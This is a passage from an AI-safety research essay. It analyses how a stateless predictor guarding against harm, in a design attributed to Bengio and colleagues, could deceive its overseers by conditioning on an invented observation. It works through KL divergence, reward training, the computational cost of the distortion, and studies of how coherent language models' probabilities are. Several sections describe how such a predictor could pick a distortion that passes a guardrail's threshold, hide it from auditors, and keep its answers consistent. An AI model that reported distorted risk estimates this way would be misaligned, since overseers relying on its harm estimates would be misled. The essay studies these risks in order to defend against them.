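For averages, the two measures favour different distributions. Minimising KL(P ‖ Q) gives

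Q(w) = P(w) / (1 + k(f(w) − m))

where k is another number chosen to meet the target. The reason is that a little extra weight on world w improves the expected log loss at a rate of P(w)/Q(w). If these rates didn't lie on a straight line when plotted against the grades, the predictor could shift weight among the grades, keep the same average, and lower its loss. For the cracks, k is about 2.38.

| | Honest distribution | I-projection, smallest KL(Q ‖ P) | Smallest KL(P ‖ Q) |
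|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 70% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Grade 1 | 20% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Grade 2 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Average grade | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| KL(Q ‖ P), nats | 0 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| KL(P ‖ Q), nats | 0 | 0.223 | 0.210 |

The I-projection divides the chance of severe cracking by almost 9, and the alternative divides it by about 5.5. Log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to something that does happen approaches zero, so a predictor trying to limit its log loss has more reason to leave some probability on the worst grade. The expected losses differ by only 0.013 nats per bridge here, but the alternative makes severe cracking, the outcome that matters most, more than 50% more likely than the I-projection does.

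The direction of the divergence also matters for training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that ordinary supervised training minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which is the direction of log loss. A common method of training with rewards penalises the divergence in the opposite direction.

### Reward as invented evidence

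Korbak and colleagues studied reinforcement learning for language models. In this method, a reward function gives each text a score, and training adjusts the model to produce texts with higher scores. If training pursued only the average reward, the best possible model would produce nothing but the highest-scoring text, or a few texts tied for first place. Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model, P. Training then tries to maximise

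average reward under Q − β × KL(Q ‖ P)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

Q(x) = P(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for text x. This is exponential tilting again, with the reward in the place of the crack grade and 1/β in the place of λ.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) presents the proof, which it describes as a known result. Substituting the formula for the tilted distribution, Q*, into the training objective gives β ln Z − β KL(Q ‖ Q*). The first term doesn't depend on Q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when Q equals Q*.

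In the bridge example, suppose the predictor answers by drawing possible worlds at random according to its probabilities, and training gives a reward of 1 for each world with a sound bridge and 0 for each with a defect. The reward multiplies the odds of a defect by e^(−1/β). With β at 1, the chance of a defect falls from 30% to 13.6%. With β at about 0.328, the multiplier is 1/21 and the chance is 2%, the same as the invented inspection produced. With β at 0.1, the chance is about 0.002%.

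The factor e^(r/β) acts as a likelihood. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying the log-likelihood in an update from the original model, and says that a strong penalty makes the update modest. Some rewards amount to conditioning in the simplest sense, the zeroing and rescaling described in the first section. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution gives zero probability to texts with curse words and multiplies the probabilities of all other texts by a common factor.

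Pressure towards a goal can therefore act like invented evidence. In the bridge example, the reward moves the predictor to the same distribution that a favourable inspection would have justified, even though nobody has learned anything about the bridge. Korbak and colleagues identify the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal according to the reward, but that assumption has no bearing on whether bridges are sound.

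Statistics has a legitimate version of this. In *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information*, Bissiri and Walker (2011) studied how to update on information to which the model assigns no probability. They represented the information with a loss function and found that KL divergence plays a central role in the resulting update. A loss is a reward with the sign reversed. Such an update is reasonable if the loss reflects something the analyst has learned, but the reward for drawing sound bridges reflects only what somebody wants to hear.

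The equivalence describes the best possible distribution, which a trained network might be unable to represent or might not reach. Korbak and colleagues add that their account does not explain why, in experiments, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

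The equivalence holds for the distribution over whatever the reward scores. In the bridge example, the reward scores possible worlds and is the same in every context, so it acts as a single observation for every question. Developers are more likely to reward written answers. If a predictor writes "30%" and training favours lower figures, the reward tilts the distribution over possible answers instead of the weights of possible worlds. Rewards that differ from question to question might push the answers in ways that no single observation about the bridge could explain.

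If training combined the reward with ordinary log loss, the penalty would be KL(P ‖ Q) and the best distribution would no longer be an exponential tilt. If the reward depended on only one claim, the best distribution would still come from Jeffrey conditioning on that claim.

### Is the smallest change the right one?

Philosophers have debated whether an honest person who learns something other than a plain fact should move to the I-projection, a rule they also call minimum relative entropy (MRE). Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, gave the main arguments in its favour. The rule agrees with ordinary conditioning when someone learns a fact, and with Jeffrey's rule when they learn new probabilities for a set of alternatives. If KL divergence is a good measure of added information, following the rule also keeps people from drawing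 conclusions that their evidence doesn't support.

He then described a case that seems to count against it, based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol, which belongs to the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. Blue and Red territory each have a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her headquarters radios that it does not know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. The radio then fails.

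The message seems to contain no information about whether Judy is in Blue territory, so most people think the probability that she is there should stay at 50%. The I-projection raises it to about 53%. If headquarters had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the figure would be about 58%, and it approaches 2/3 as the stated probability approaches 1. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to "indulge in wishful thinking" as the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters grew.

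The split used earlier explains the increase. Moving the probabilities within Red territory from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4 has a divergence of 0.131 nats, which KL(Q ‖ P) multiplies by Q's probability of being in Red territory. Lowering that probability slightly reduces the total, from 0.0654 nats with Blue at 50% to 0.0633 with Blue at 53.3%. KL(P ‖ Q) instead multiplies the divergence within Red territory by P's probability of being there, which is fixed at 1/2, so minimising it leaves Blue at 50%, as most people expect. The increase in Blue looks like wishful thinking, but it comes from the direction of the divergence and reduces the total by only 0.002 nats.

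Defenders of the rule have replied that the intuitive answer has its own problem in the limiting case, an argument van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. If headquarters says that the probability of the Headquarters area, given that Judy is in Red territory, is 1, she learns that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning then leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3. An answer that stays at 50% for every message short of certainty would have to jump to 2/3 at certainty, while the I-projection rises to it smoothly.

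Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, rather than an instruction about what Judy should believe, so she can condition on it in the ordinary way. She starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities that headquarters might assign to the four areas, and after the message her probability of being in Blue territory is still 50%. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that this requires assumptions the story doesn't supply, such as which other messages headquarters might have sent. What counts as uniform also depends on how one describes the possibilities.

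Their method suggests an answer to Williams. Suppose Judy adopts the average of the probabilities that headquarters might hold. If she conditions on the announced probability within Red territory being 1, Blue stays at 50%. But if she conditions on headquarters giving the Red Second Company area a probability of zero, Blue rises to 2/3. The two announcements are logically equivalent, but they give different answers because each has probability zero in advance, and conditioning on such an event depends on which quantity Judy thinks she has learned. So the jump at the limit need not be a mistake.

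*A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all, and identifies a distance function that supports this solution. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues instead that an intuitive approach to the case supports the I-projection.

A more general objection treats the rule as a policy for every possible message. The I-projection raises the probability of Blue after any message except one that gives even odds. This pattern conflicts with the reflection principle, and Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy should then raise the probability before she hears the message. Grünwald and Halpern cite Teddy Seidenfeld's proof that conditioning can't give the same answer as the I-projection in this case, even with a larger set of possibilities that includes what headquarters might say.

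Their own theorem covers simpler messages. Suppose someone might receive either of two messages, each of which gives new probabilities for the same two overlapping claims, such as "the bridge has a defect" and "traffic will be restricted". Unless both messages reduce to a case of Jeffrey's rule, the I-projection cannot match proper conditioning for both. Even Jeffrey's rule matches it only under a condition on how the messages arise, which they consider hard to satisfy in general. They add that the I-projection comes close to proper conditioning when the information is an average over many observations, as it is in many successful applications. Other researchers have defended the I-projection by deriving it from general principles that a method of updating should satisfy.

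These results are consistent with the theorem of Diaconis and Zabell, by which almost any change could have come from conditioning on something. Diaconis and Zabell ask whether some evidence could explain one particular change, while Seidenfeld, Grünwald and Halpern fix the possible messages in advance and ask whether the rule responds properly to them. Judy's move from 50% to 53% on its own could have come from conditioning on an event with a probability of up to 71%. A predictor that always conditions on the same invented observation makes only one such change, so the objection to the I-projection as a policy for honest learners doesn't prevent a dishonest predictor from using it.

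### A distorting predictor need not make the smallest change

A distorting predictor need not choose the I-projection. A reward with a KL penalty would push it toward that choice, but training on log loss alone gives no reason to prefer the I-projection for averages. A predictor with a goal might also prioritize avoiding detection over minimizing either divergence. KL divergence weights each world by its probability, whether or not an auditor is likely to ask about it. A predictor trying to report a lower chance of a scan anomaly might therefore accept a divergence of 0.176 nats instead of 0.092 to keep its description of the scanner honest.

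The predictor might also choose a named story over soft evidence, even when the story diverges more from the honest distribution. Suppose the city has certainly carried out a second inspection, but the predictor has not seen the result, and the honest probability of a pass is 60%. Conditioning on a pass gives a defect a 2% chance, but it also fixes the inspection result. Over worlds that include this result, the divergence is ln(1/0.60), or 0.511 nats. For the stricter inspection, which has a 30% chance of a pass, it is 1.204 nats. Soft evidence with a ratio of 1/21 gives the same 2% with a divergence of only 0.276 nats.

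The I-projection still gives a useful minimum. Any distribution that gives a defect a 2% chance departs from the honest one by at least 0.276 nats. If the honest probabilities are right, its expected excess log loss on the complete description of the bridge is at least 0.577 nats. Both minimums are much smaller for unlikely harms. Lowering the chance of a defect from 2% to 0.1% makes the danger look 20 times less likely, but requires a divergence of only 0.016 nats and an expected excess log loss of only 0.041 nats.

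## How much extra computation does the invented observation cost?

KL divergence measures how far the false distribution is from the honest one, but not how much computation it takes to answer from the false one. That computation includes choosing the invented observation E, storing it, applying it to every question, and hiding it from auditors. Applying E takes little computation under fairly weak assumptions. It is much less clear that choosing E does too, because this requires foreseeing which change in the answers would serve the goal.

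### Applying the observation to a question

To answer a question y in a context x, a distorting predictor computes P(y | x, E) instead of P(y | x). An honest predictor already has to handle every kind of context. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the context is normally a list of conditions joined by "and", each of which may contain alternatives joined by "or", so E adds one more condition to the list.

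Soft evidence has no sentence to put on the list, but the predictor can calculate its effect from honest answers. Let A be the claim that the bridge has a defect. With a likelihood ratio of 1/21,

Q(y | x) = [P(A | x) × P(y | x, A) / 21 + P(not-A | x) × P(y | x, not-A)] / [P(A | x) / 21 + P(not-A | x)]

For the chance of a scan anomaly, the formula gives (0.3 × 0.9 / 21 + 0.7 × 0.1) / (0.3 / 21 + 0.7), or 11.6%, as before. It needs only three honest probabilities, because P(not-A | x) is 1 − P(A | x). So a distorted answer takes about as much computation as three honest ones, however large the world model is.

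Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that adding an observation always takes little extra computation. The main results concern Bayesian networks, which represent each variable as a node and specify its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a method that is fast for every network. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose each of the puzzle's n yes-or-no variables is a fair coin, and a final node is true if the coins solve the puzzle. The probability that this node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so anyone who can compute it exactly can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

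Approximate answers are easier to get than exact ones, but a single observation can remove this advantage. Kwisthout contrasts approximation with and without evidence in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Without evidence, one can estimate a probability by running the model forward many times and counting how often the outcome occurs; 2,500 runs give a standard error of at most one percentage point. With evidence, Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard, even if the evidence is a single variable. The puzzle illustrates the difficulty. If it has 50 variables and one solution, conditioning on the final node selects one combination of coins out of about 10¹⁵, which forward runs will almost never produce.

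An invented observation could therefore make an easy question intractable, but the invented second inspection of the bridge would not. Kwisthout notes that forward sampling still works if the evidence is not too improbable, and the bridge has a 60% probability of passing this inspection. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, also trace the hardness to networks that contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. According to Huggins, their fast method for networks without such extremes requires a limit on the ratio by which the probability of any variable's value can change when the nodes pointing to it change. In the bridge example, this ratio is 9 for the scan and 21 for the invented inspection, and neither is extreme.

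These are worst-case results, and they apply to honest predictors too. A predictor that covers a whole city will have to approximate in some contexts, and Bengio and colleagues expect that a trained predictor will never represent a consistent distribution exactly. E adds a step that the predictor might perform better on some questions than on others, but it doesn't introduce a new kind of difficulty. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks combine evidence reliably enough.

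### Sampling and reweighting

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to condition on E. The predictor draws possible worlds from P and discards those in which E is false. It needs 1/P(E) draws on average for each world it keeps. That is about 1.7 draws for the bridge inspection and a million for a one-in-a-million event.

Conditioning on evidence that everything is fine takes more computation when the context suggests danger, because the number of draws depends on P(E | x), the probability of the evidence given the context. If the scan has shown an anomaly, the chance that a second inspection would pass the bridge falls to 20%, and the predictor needs 4.9 draws for each one it keeps. If the user asks what would happen given a defect, it needs 25.

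Improbable evidence doesn't always require much extra computation, though. In the earlier case of 50 unrelated bridges, the combined evidence has a probability of at most about 1 in 20 million. A predictor that drew all 50 bridges together and rejected the whole set whenever one failed would need about 20 million attempts. If it drew each bridge separately, it would need 1.4 draws per bridge, or about 70 in total, compared with 50 for an honest predictor. The calculation becomes long if the claims depend on each other so much that the predictor can't handle them separately.

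Reweighting avoids discarding samples. Suppose the predictor has already drawn 1,000 worlds from P, 300 with a defect and 700 without. It gives each world with a defect a weight of 1/21 and every other world a weight of 1. The total weight is 300/21 + 700, or about 714.3, of which 14.3, or 2%, belongs to worlds with a defect.

The predictor loses some precision, because 300 of its samples now count for very little. If independent samples each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance

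σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

The plain average of n equally weighted samples has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the bridge, the effective sample size is 714.3² / (300/441 + 700), or about 728, which is about 73% of the 1,000 samples. This formula is a rule of thumb, and it understates the precision of reweighting on some questions. Only about 20 of 1,000 worlds drawn directly from Q would have a defect, but the reweighted set has 300, so it gives a more precise estimate of what would happen if there were a defect.

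Reweighting always keeps at least as large an effective share as rejection sampling. If the weights are Q/P, their average under P is 1, so the effective share is 1 divided by the average squared weight. No weight exceeds M, the largest ratio of Q to P, so the average squared weight is at most M. The effective share is therefore at least 1/M, the highest probability E can have.

| Honest and reported chance of a defect | Draws per world kept, with the most probable E | Effective share kept by reweighting |
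|---|---|---|
| 30% reported as 2% | 1.4 | 73% |
| 2% reported as 0.1% | 1.02 | 98% |
| 2% reported as 30% | 15 | 20% |

So playing down a harm that is already unlikely takes almost no extra computation, while a false alarm is more expensive.

### Three ways a network could carry the observation

A neural network does not have to draw samples for each question. In amortized inference, developers train a network to output the result of probabilistic inference in one pass, so most of the computation happens during training. E could be in the network's input, its internal representation, or its weights.

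Adding E to the input means inserting a sentence into the context. If the context has 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and E has 20, the network processes 1% more tokens. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the computation needed to compare every pair of tokens grows by about 2%. This method assumes only that the network responds correctly to an extra claim in its context, which honest users also need it to do. However, a predictor cannot write its own input. In the Scientist AI design, ordinary code called the scaffold prepares the queries, so it would have to insert the sentence, and anyone who read the full queries would see it.

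The network could instead shift an internal representation by a fixed amount. Suppose one of its layers represents the log-odds of a defect. The invented inspection adds ln(1/21), or −3.04, to that value. If the scan has shown an anomaly, the log-odds without the invented inspection are 1.35. The shift changes them to −1.69, a probability of 15.5%, which is the correct distorted answer. If the layer consists of 4,096 numbers, the shift takes at most 4,096 additions, which is negligible in a large network.

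This method assumes much more about the network. Evidence about the defect must move the representation in the same direction in every context, by an amount proportional to the weight of evidence. The network must also use that representation whenever another answer depends on the defect. If the network computed the chance of an anomaly without using the representation, it would still answer 34%, and the shift would produce the same contradiction as the crude distortion. Shifting the final outputs by a constant would not work, because the log-odds must fall by 3.04 for a defect and by 1.37 for an anomaly, but stay the same for an anomaly given a defect. The shift must also apply only to the right bridge, or the network would lower its estimates for every other bridge too.

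A fixed shift is equivalent to soft evidence, which can differ from a named observation. Suppose the city carries out the second inspection, the bridge passes, and a user includes the result in the context. The honest chance of a defect is now 2%. A predictor that conditions on the named inspection also gives 2%, because E adds nothing to the context. A predictor that applies the fixed shift multiplies the odds by 1/21 again and gives 0.1%. Both predictors are coherent, but they use different distributions.

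Building the shift into the weights removes the extra work per question. Many networks add a constant, called a bias, to the numbers a layer produces. Training could change those constants by the amount of the shift, and the network would then perform as many operations as before. Training could also spread the distortion across many weights, so that no single part of the network corresponds to E. The rewards described in the previous section might do this. The method assumes that the network can represent Q as well as it can represent P, and that what it learns from the training questions carries over to new ones.

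The disadvantage is that the network may no longer contain the honest distribution. A predictor with a goal might need honest probabilities to judge whether a distortion is useful, or to answer accurately on other subjects. It would then have to represent both distributions and switch between them. If it needed both for the same question, a second pass would double the computation.

### Reasoning through intermediate statements

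A predictor may also work through intermediate statements before it answers. In the Scientist AI design, these come from the Explainer, the component that proposes explanations. The predictor draws truth values for them using its own probabilities, and the system averages the resulting answers over several draws.

Suppose a user asks whether the city will restrict traffic on the bridge next year, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the bridge has a serious defect". The probability of a restriction is 80% if there is a defect and 10% if there is not. The honest answer is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 31%. A predictor that conditions on E throughout gives 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.4%, the same answer it would give if asked directly.

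If the predictor applied E to the direct question but not to the intermediate statement, it would answer 11.4% directly and 31% through the intermediate statement. But it could safely leave E out of the 80% and 10% figures, as long as an inspection affects traffic only through what it indicates about the defect. This might not hold for a named inspection, for example if a pass certificate made the city slower to act even when there was a defect. The predictor would then have to apply E to those figures too.

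A scaffold that has to insert E at every step has more chances to make such mistakes in a longer chain of reasoning. If E is in the weights or in a shift that the network always applies, every step includes it automatically, because the same predictor evaluates all the statements.

If the predictor conditions on E throughout, a misleading rationale supports its conclusion and the consistency rules hold. This affects the argument that a misleading explanation would break those rules. Bengio and colleagues say that a falsely low estimate of harm built from such a chain "cannot be plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free". The training objective still penalizes the predictor, because the predictor has to give a false probability at the step that assesses the defect, and the objective reaches its minimum only at the honest distribution. How much protection this offers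 depends on the size of the penalty, which is separate from consistency.

### Why a predictor without memory can still use a fixed observation

The Scientist AI predictor is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of earlier queries. Bengio and colleagues see this as a defence against strategies that need memory, but the predictor can condition on the same invented evidence in every query without memory if E is a fixed part of the network. A calculator with the wrong value of π stored in it would give areas and circumferences that agree with each other, without remembering any previous calculation.

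Statelessness is a bigger obstacle if the predictor hasn't stored E. The predictor would then have to choose E again for every question and make the same choice each time, however the question is worded.

Because the predictor is stateless, it also can't adapt E to its earlier answers. Suppose it answers an auditor's question by saying that the city probably paid for a second inspection, and the auditor finds no payment. A human liar might drop the inspection story and invent a favourable scan instead. The predictor has no record of the exchange, so it keeps relying on the inspection until a question mentions the missing payment. If the auditor then states that no second inspection took place, E and the context can't both be true, and the formula for conditioning divides zero by zero. The predictor would need a separate rule for such cases. Soft evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't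 require any particular event to have occurred.

A fixed E also loses influence as real evidence accumulates. If two independent scans have shown anomalies, the honest chance of a defect is 97%, and the distorted answer is 62%. After three, they are 99.7% and 94%. To keep answering 2% after just one anomaly, the predictor would need a likelihood ratio of 1/189 instead of 1/21. It could calculate that ratio from the current question, without any memory, but its answers would no longer be coherent, because its other answers imply a 15.5% chance of a defect after an anomaly.

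The surrounding system can reintroduce memory, however. In the 2026 design, the context for the guardrail's estimates of harm may include a history of earlier queries. If that history, or text that a user pastes into a question, also contained the earlier answers, the predictor could adjust its invented evidence to fit them. Two auditors with different histories might then receive answers based on different inventions and could find contradictions by comparing those answers.

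### Choosing and storing the observation

A simple observation takes very little space to store. Soft evidence consists of one number and a label for the claim it applies to, and a named observation may be a single sentence. But the theorem of Diaconis and Zabell guarantees only that some evidence would produce a given distortion, not that this evidence has a short description. Twenty yes-or-no claims allow about a million possible worlds, and unless the distortion follows a simple pattern, it could require a separate likelihood for each one.

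Choosing E is easy once the predictor has a target for one answer, because dividing the target odds by the honest odds gives the likelihood ratio E must have.

Finding the right target is harder, because the predictor would have to estimate the guardrail's threshold before choosing E. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated chance of harm above 5%, where the harm is a defect. A likelihood ratio of about 1/8 is enough to bring the estimate below that threshold. If the developers lower the threshold to 1%, even a ratio of 1/21 fails, because the predictor still reports 2%. It would need about 1/42. A much stronger distortion would pass either threshold, but it would also be further from the truth and might be easier to notice.

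The predictor would also have to foresee how people will act on all its other answers, most of which answer questions nobody has asked yet. For example, an estimate that gets one action past a guardrail might also lead the city to cancel repairs that the predictor's plan depends on. Working this out requires a model of how people respond to the predictor, as well as an accurate model of bridges.

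Results on a related problem suggest that the search could become very hard. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) studied how to choose the most useful observations when each one takes substantial resources, such as which temperature sensors to read in a building. They found efficient methods for chains, in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. For polytrees, which are networks without loops, they proved that the problem is NP^PP-complete, even though ordinary inference in polytrees can be efficient. Researchers believe NP^PP-complete problems are significantly harder than NP-complete ones. Even calculating how much a given set of observations would help a decision-maker can be intractable in a very simple network.

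These results don't transfer directly to invented evidence. Krause and Guestrin's method chooses what to observe before the results are known, so it averages over everything the sensors might show. A distorting predictor can choose the result too, so it doesn't need that average. It also doesn't need the best possible E, only one that is good enough for its purpose. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that selections of informative observations can be guaranteed to be close to the best, even though finding the best is intractable. Still, the comparison shows that efficient inference doesn't make it easy to find the most useful evidence.

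A developer could deliberately choose E, or training with rewards could find a useful distortion by trial and error and store it in the weights. In either case, the predictor would not have to choose E itself. Bengio and colleagues try to rule out the second case by forbidding any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers. If they succeed, a distortion that serves a goal would have to arise by accident or from planning inside the network, and that planning would have to account for the thresholds and human reactions described above.

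### Hiding the observation

How hard E is to hide depends on how the predictor encodes it and on what auditors can inspect. If E is a sentence in the input, someone must keep it out of the logs. A shift in the representation leaves no text, but an auditor who can inspect the network's internal values might find it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold non-verbal beliefs that never appear in its explanations. A constant of −3.04 added to one internal value could be such a belief.

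The predictor could also try to hide E by answering honestly whenever an auditor can check the answer. It would have to recognise those questions and keep the honest distribution available for them. But these exceptions can undo the coherence that made E useful. If auditors know from past records how often scans of comparable bridges show anomalies, the predictor might report the honest 34% for this bridge too, which would bring back the contradiction in the crude distortion.

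## Do trained networks combine evidence consistently enough for this to work?

The bridge predictor described so far conditions perfectly, but trained networks only approximate conditioning. Bengio and colleagues describe a single pass through a neural network as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", where "out of distribution" means on inputs unlike its training data. If a network takes full account of an invented observation in some answers but not in others, its answers will contradict each other.

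An honest network's answers also contradict each other, so an auditor who finds a contradiction needs to know whether it is larger than those the same network produces when it answers honestly.

### Networks trained to output posteriors

Neural posterior estimation is an established form of amortized inference. A researcher writes a simulator, for example of how bridges age, and runs it many times with different hidden conditions. Each run pairs a hidden condition with the observations it produced. A network learns from these pairs to turn observations into a posterior, a probability distribution over the hidden condition given the observations. The researcher then enters a real observation, and the network returns an approximate posterior in one pass.

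*Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) points out that early demonstrations used synthetic data from the simulator itself, so they never tested the network on an observation unlike its training data. Real data often differ from simulated data because simulators simplify. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) examines how two versions of the method handle such data. The network compresses each observation into summary statistics and derives a posterior from them. An observation from outside the training region produces outlying summaries, and the resulting posterior may be wrong. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), citing 2022 work by Cannon and colleagues, says such posteriors are often overconfident or misleading. *Simulation-based Criticism of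 Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) attributes the problem to the networks' flexibility, which makes them prone to overfitting the simulations they learn from.

These failures can mix two errors. The simulator may be wrong about the world, or the network may fail to compute the posterior that the simulator implies. Only the second error can make the answers incoherent. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (2022) helps to separate the two by training a network on data from a linear model and then applying it to several non-linear data sets. The linear model was wrong for these data, but the network's fitted lines stayed close to those from the exact posterior median under that model. So a network can come close to the answer its model implies even on unfamiliar data, although a linear model is an easy case.

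A pass on the invented bridge inspection is common on its own, since 60% of bridges would pass, but it can be rare in combination with real evidence. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 simulated bridges, each with three independent scans and a second inspection. About 2,190 of them would have three anomalies, but only about 93 would have three anomalies and a pass. The network therefore has the fewest examples to learn from when favourable invented evidence is combined with the strongest real evidence of danger. It might then give the pass too much or too little weight, and either error could contradict its other answers.

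### Do language models' probabilities agree with each other?

No simulator defines the right posterior for a general-purpose language model, but researchers can check whether its answers fit together. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. The models' errors followed the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero on average, while sums with more plus terms were too high. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

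Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that itself involves imaginary observations. In the "Bayesian Sampler" theory of human judgment, a person estimates a probability θ by drawing N samples in their head and combining them with a prior. The average answer is then

N / (N + 2β) × θ + β / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the prior. With N = 18 and β = 1, this is 0.9θ + 0.05, as if the person had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to 18 samples. Adding imaginary data to a single underlying distribution would keep the answers coherent, but here each answer gets its own additions, so the answers stop agreeing. The models' responses did not clearly favour this theory over a rival one, in which random noise corrupts the samples.

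More recent models still make such errors. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the error expected from random variation between repeated calls. The probabilities that each of the three labels applied should also add up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14.

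The same researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning mode off, and read its probabilities in two ways. The probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word missed by 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs it rejected both the statement and its negation. The probabilities it wrote out as numbers missed by 0.122, with the average error in the opposite direction. A language model may therefore have no single set of probabilities that an auditor could call its answers. The two sets already disagree, so if an invented observation shifted the written figures more than the next-word probabilities, that would not prove distortion.

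Error rates also depend on which rule is tested. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, wrongly rated "A and B" as more probable than A in 0–10% of cases. In another test, the same models' probabilities should have moved in only one direction as a "dose" increased, but they reversed direction in 28–33% of cases.

### Answers that depend on a hidden cause

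The law of total probability is the check most relevant to the bridge. The crude distortion violated it, and the Scientist AI design relies on it when averaging over intermediate statements. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested it on seven current models, none of which had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose.

In one of Potash's items, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, and the model has to judge from past reports which kind each source is. In separate calls, the model estimates how likely the plant is to close, how likely a particular newspaper is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close if the newspaper is careful or careless. The model can't see its answers from other calls, which matches the stateless use of a Scientist AI predictor. The correct probability that the plant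 closes is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other estimates.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation from rewording | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16 |
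| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 32 |

Potash calculated the persistent gap from a smaller set of questions, each asked in three wordings. It is a root-mean-square, so a few large errors can raise it above the average gap. The persistent gap is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The average gap is less than two percentage points for the two most coherent models.

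The models were nearly perfect on synthetic items that stated every number. Gaps grew when the models had to turn words such as "usually" into probabilities and combine several linked claims. On the hardest group of items, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Estimates of real harm are likely to resemble these items more than the ones that stated every number, because nobody supplies the probabilities in advance.

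Bengio and colleagues hope that averaging over intermediate statements will improve coherence. In Potash's tests, the answer implied by a model's other figures was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39–49% of questions, depending on the model. Current models do not benefit automatically, but these results don't rule out a benefit after the training Bengio and colleagues propose.

Coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B questions about future events, using 30 scenarios per model, and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one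 chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation connecting separate conversations.

For a stateless predictor, separate chats are the relevant case. The earlier argument that such a predictor could use the same invented observation in every query assumed that its answers all come from a single stored distribution. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested have no such stable distribution, even when they answer honestly.

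### Do models update correctly on evidence in a prompt?

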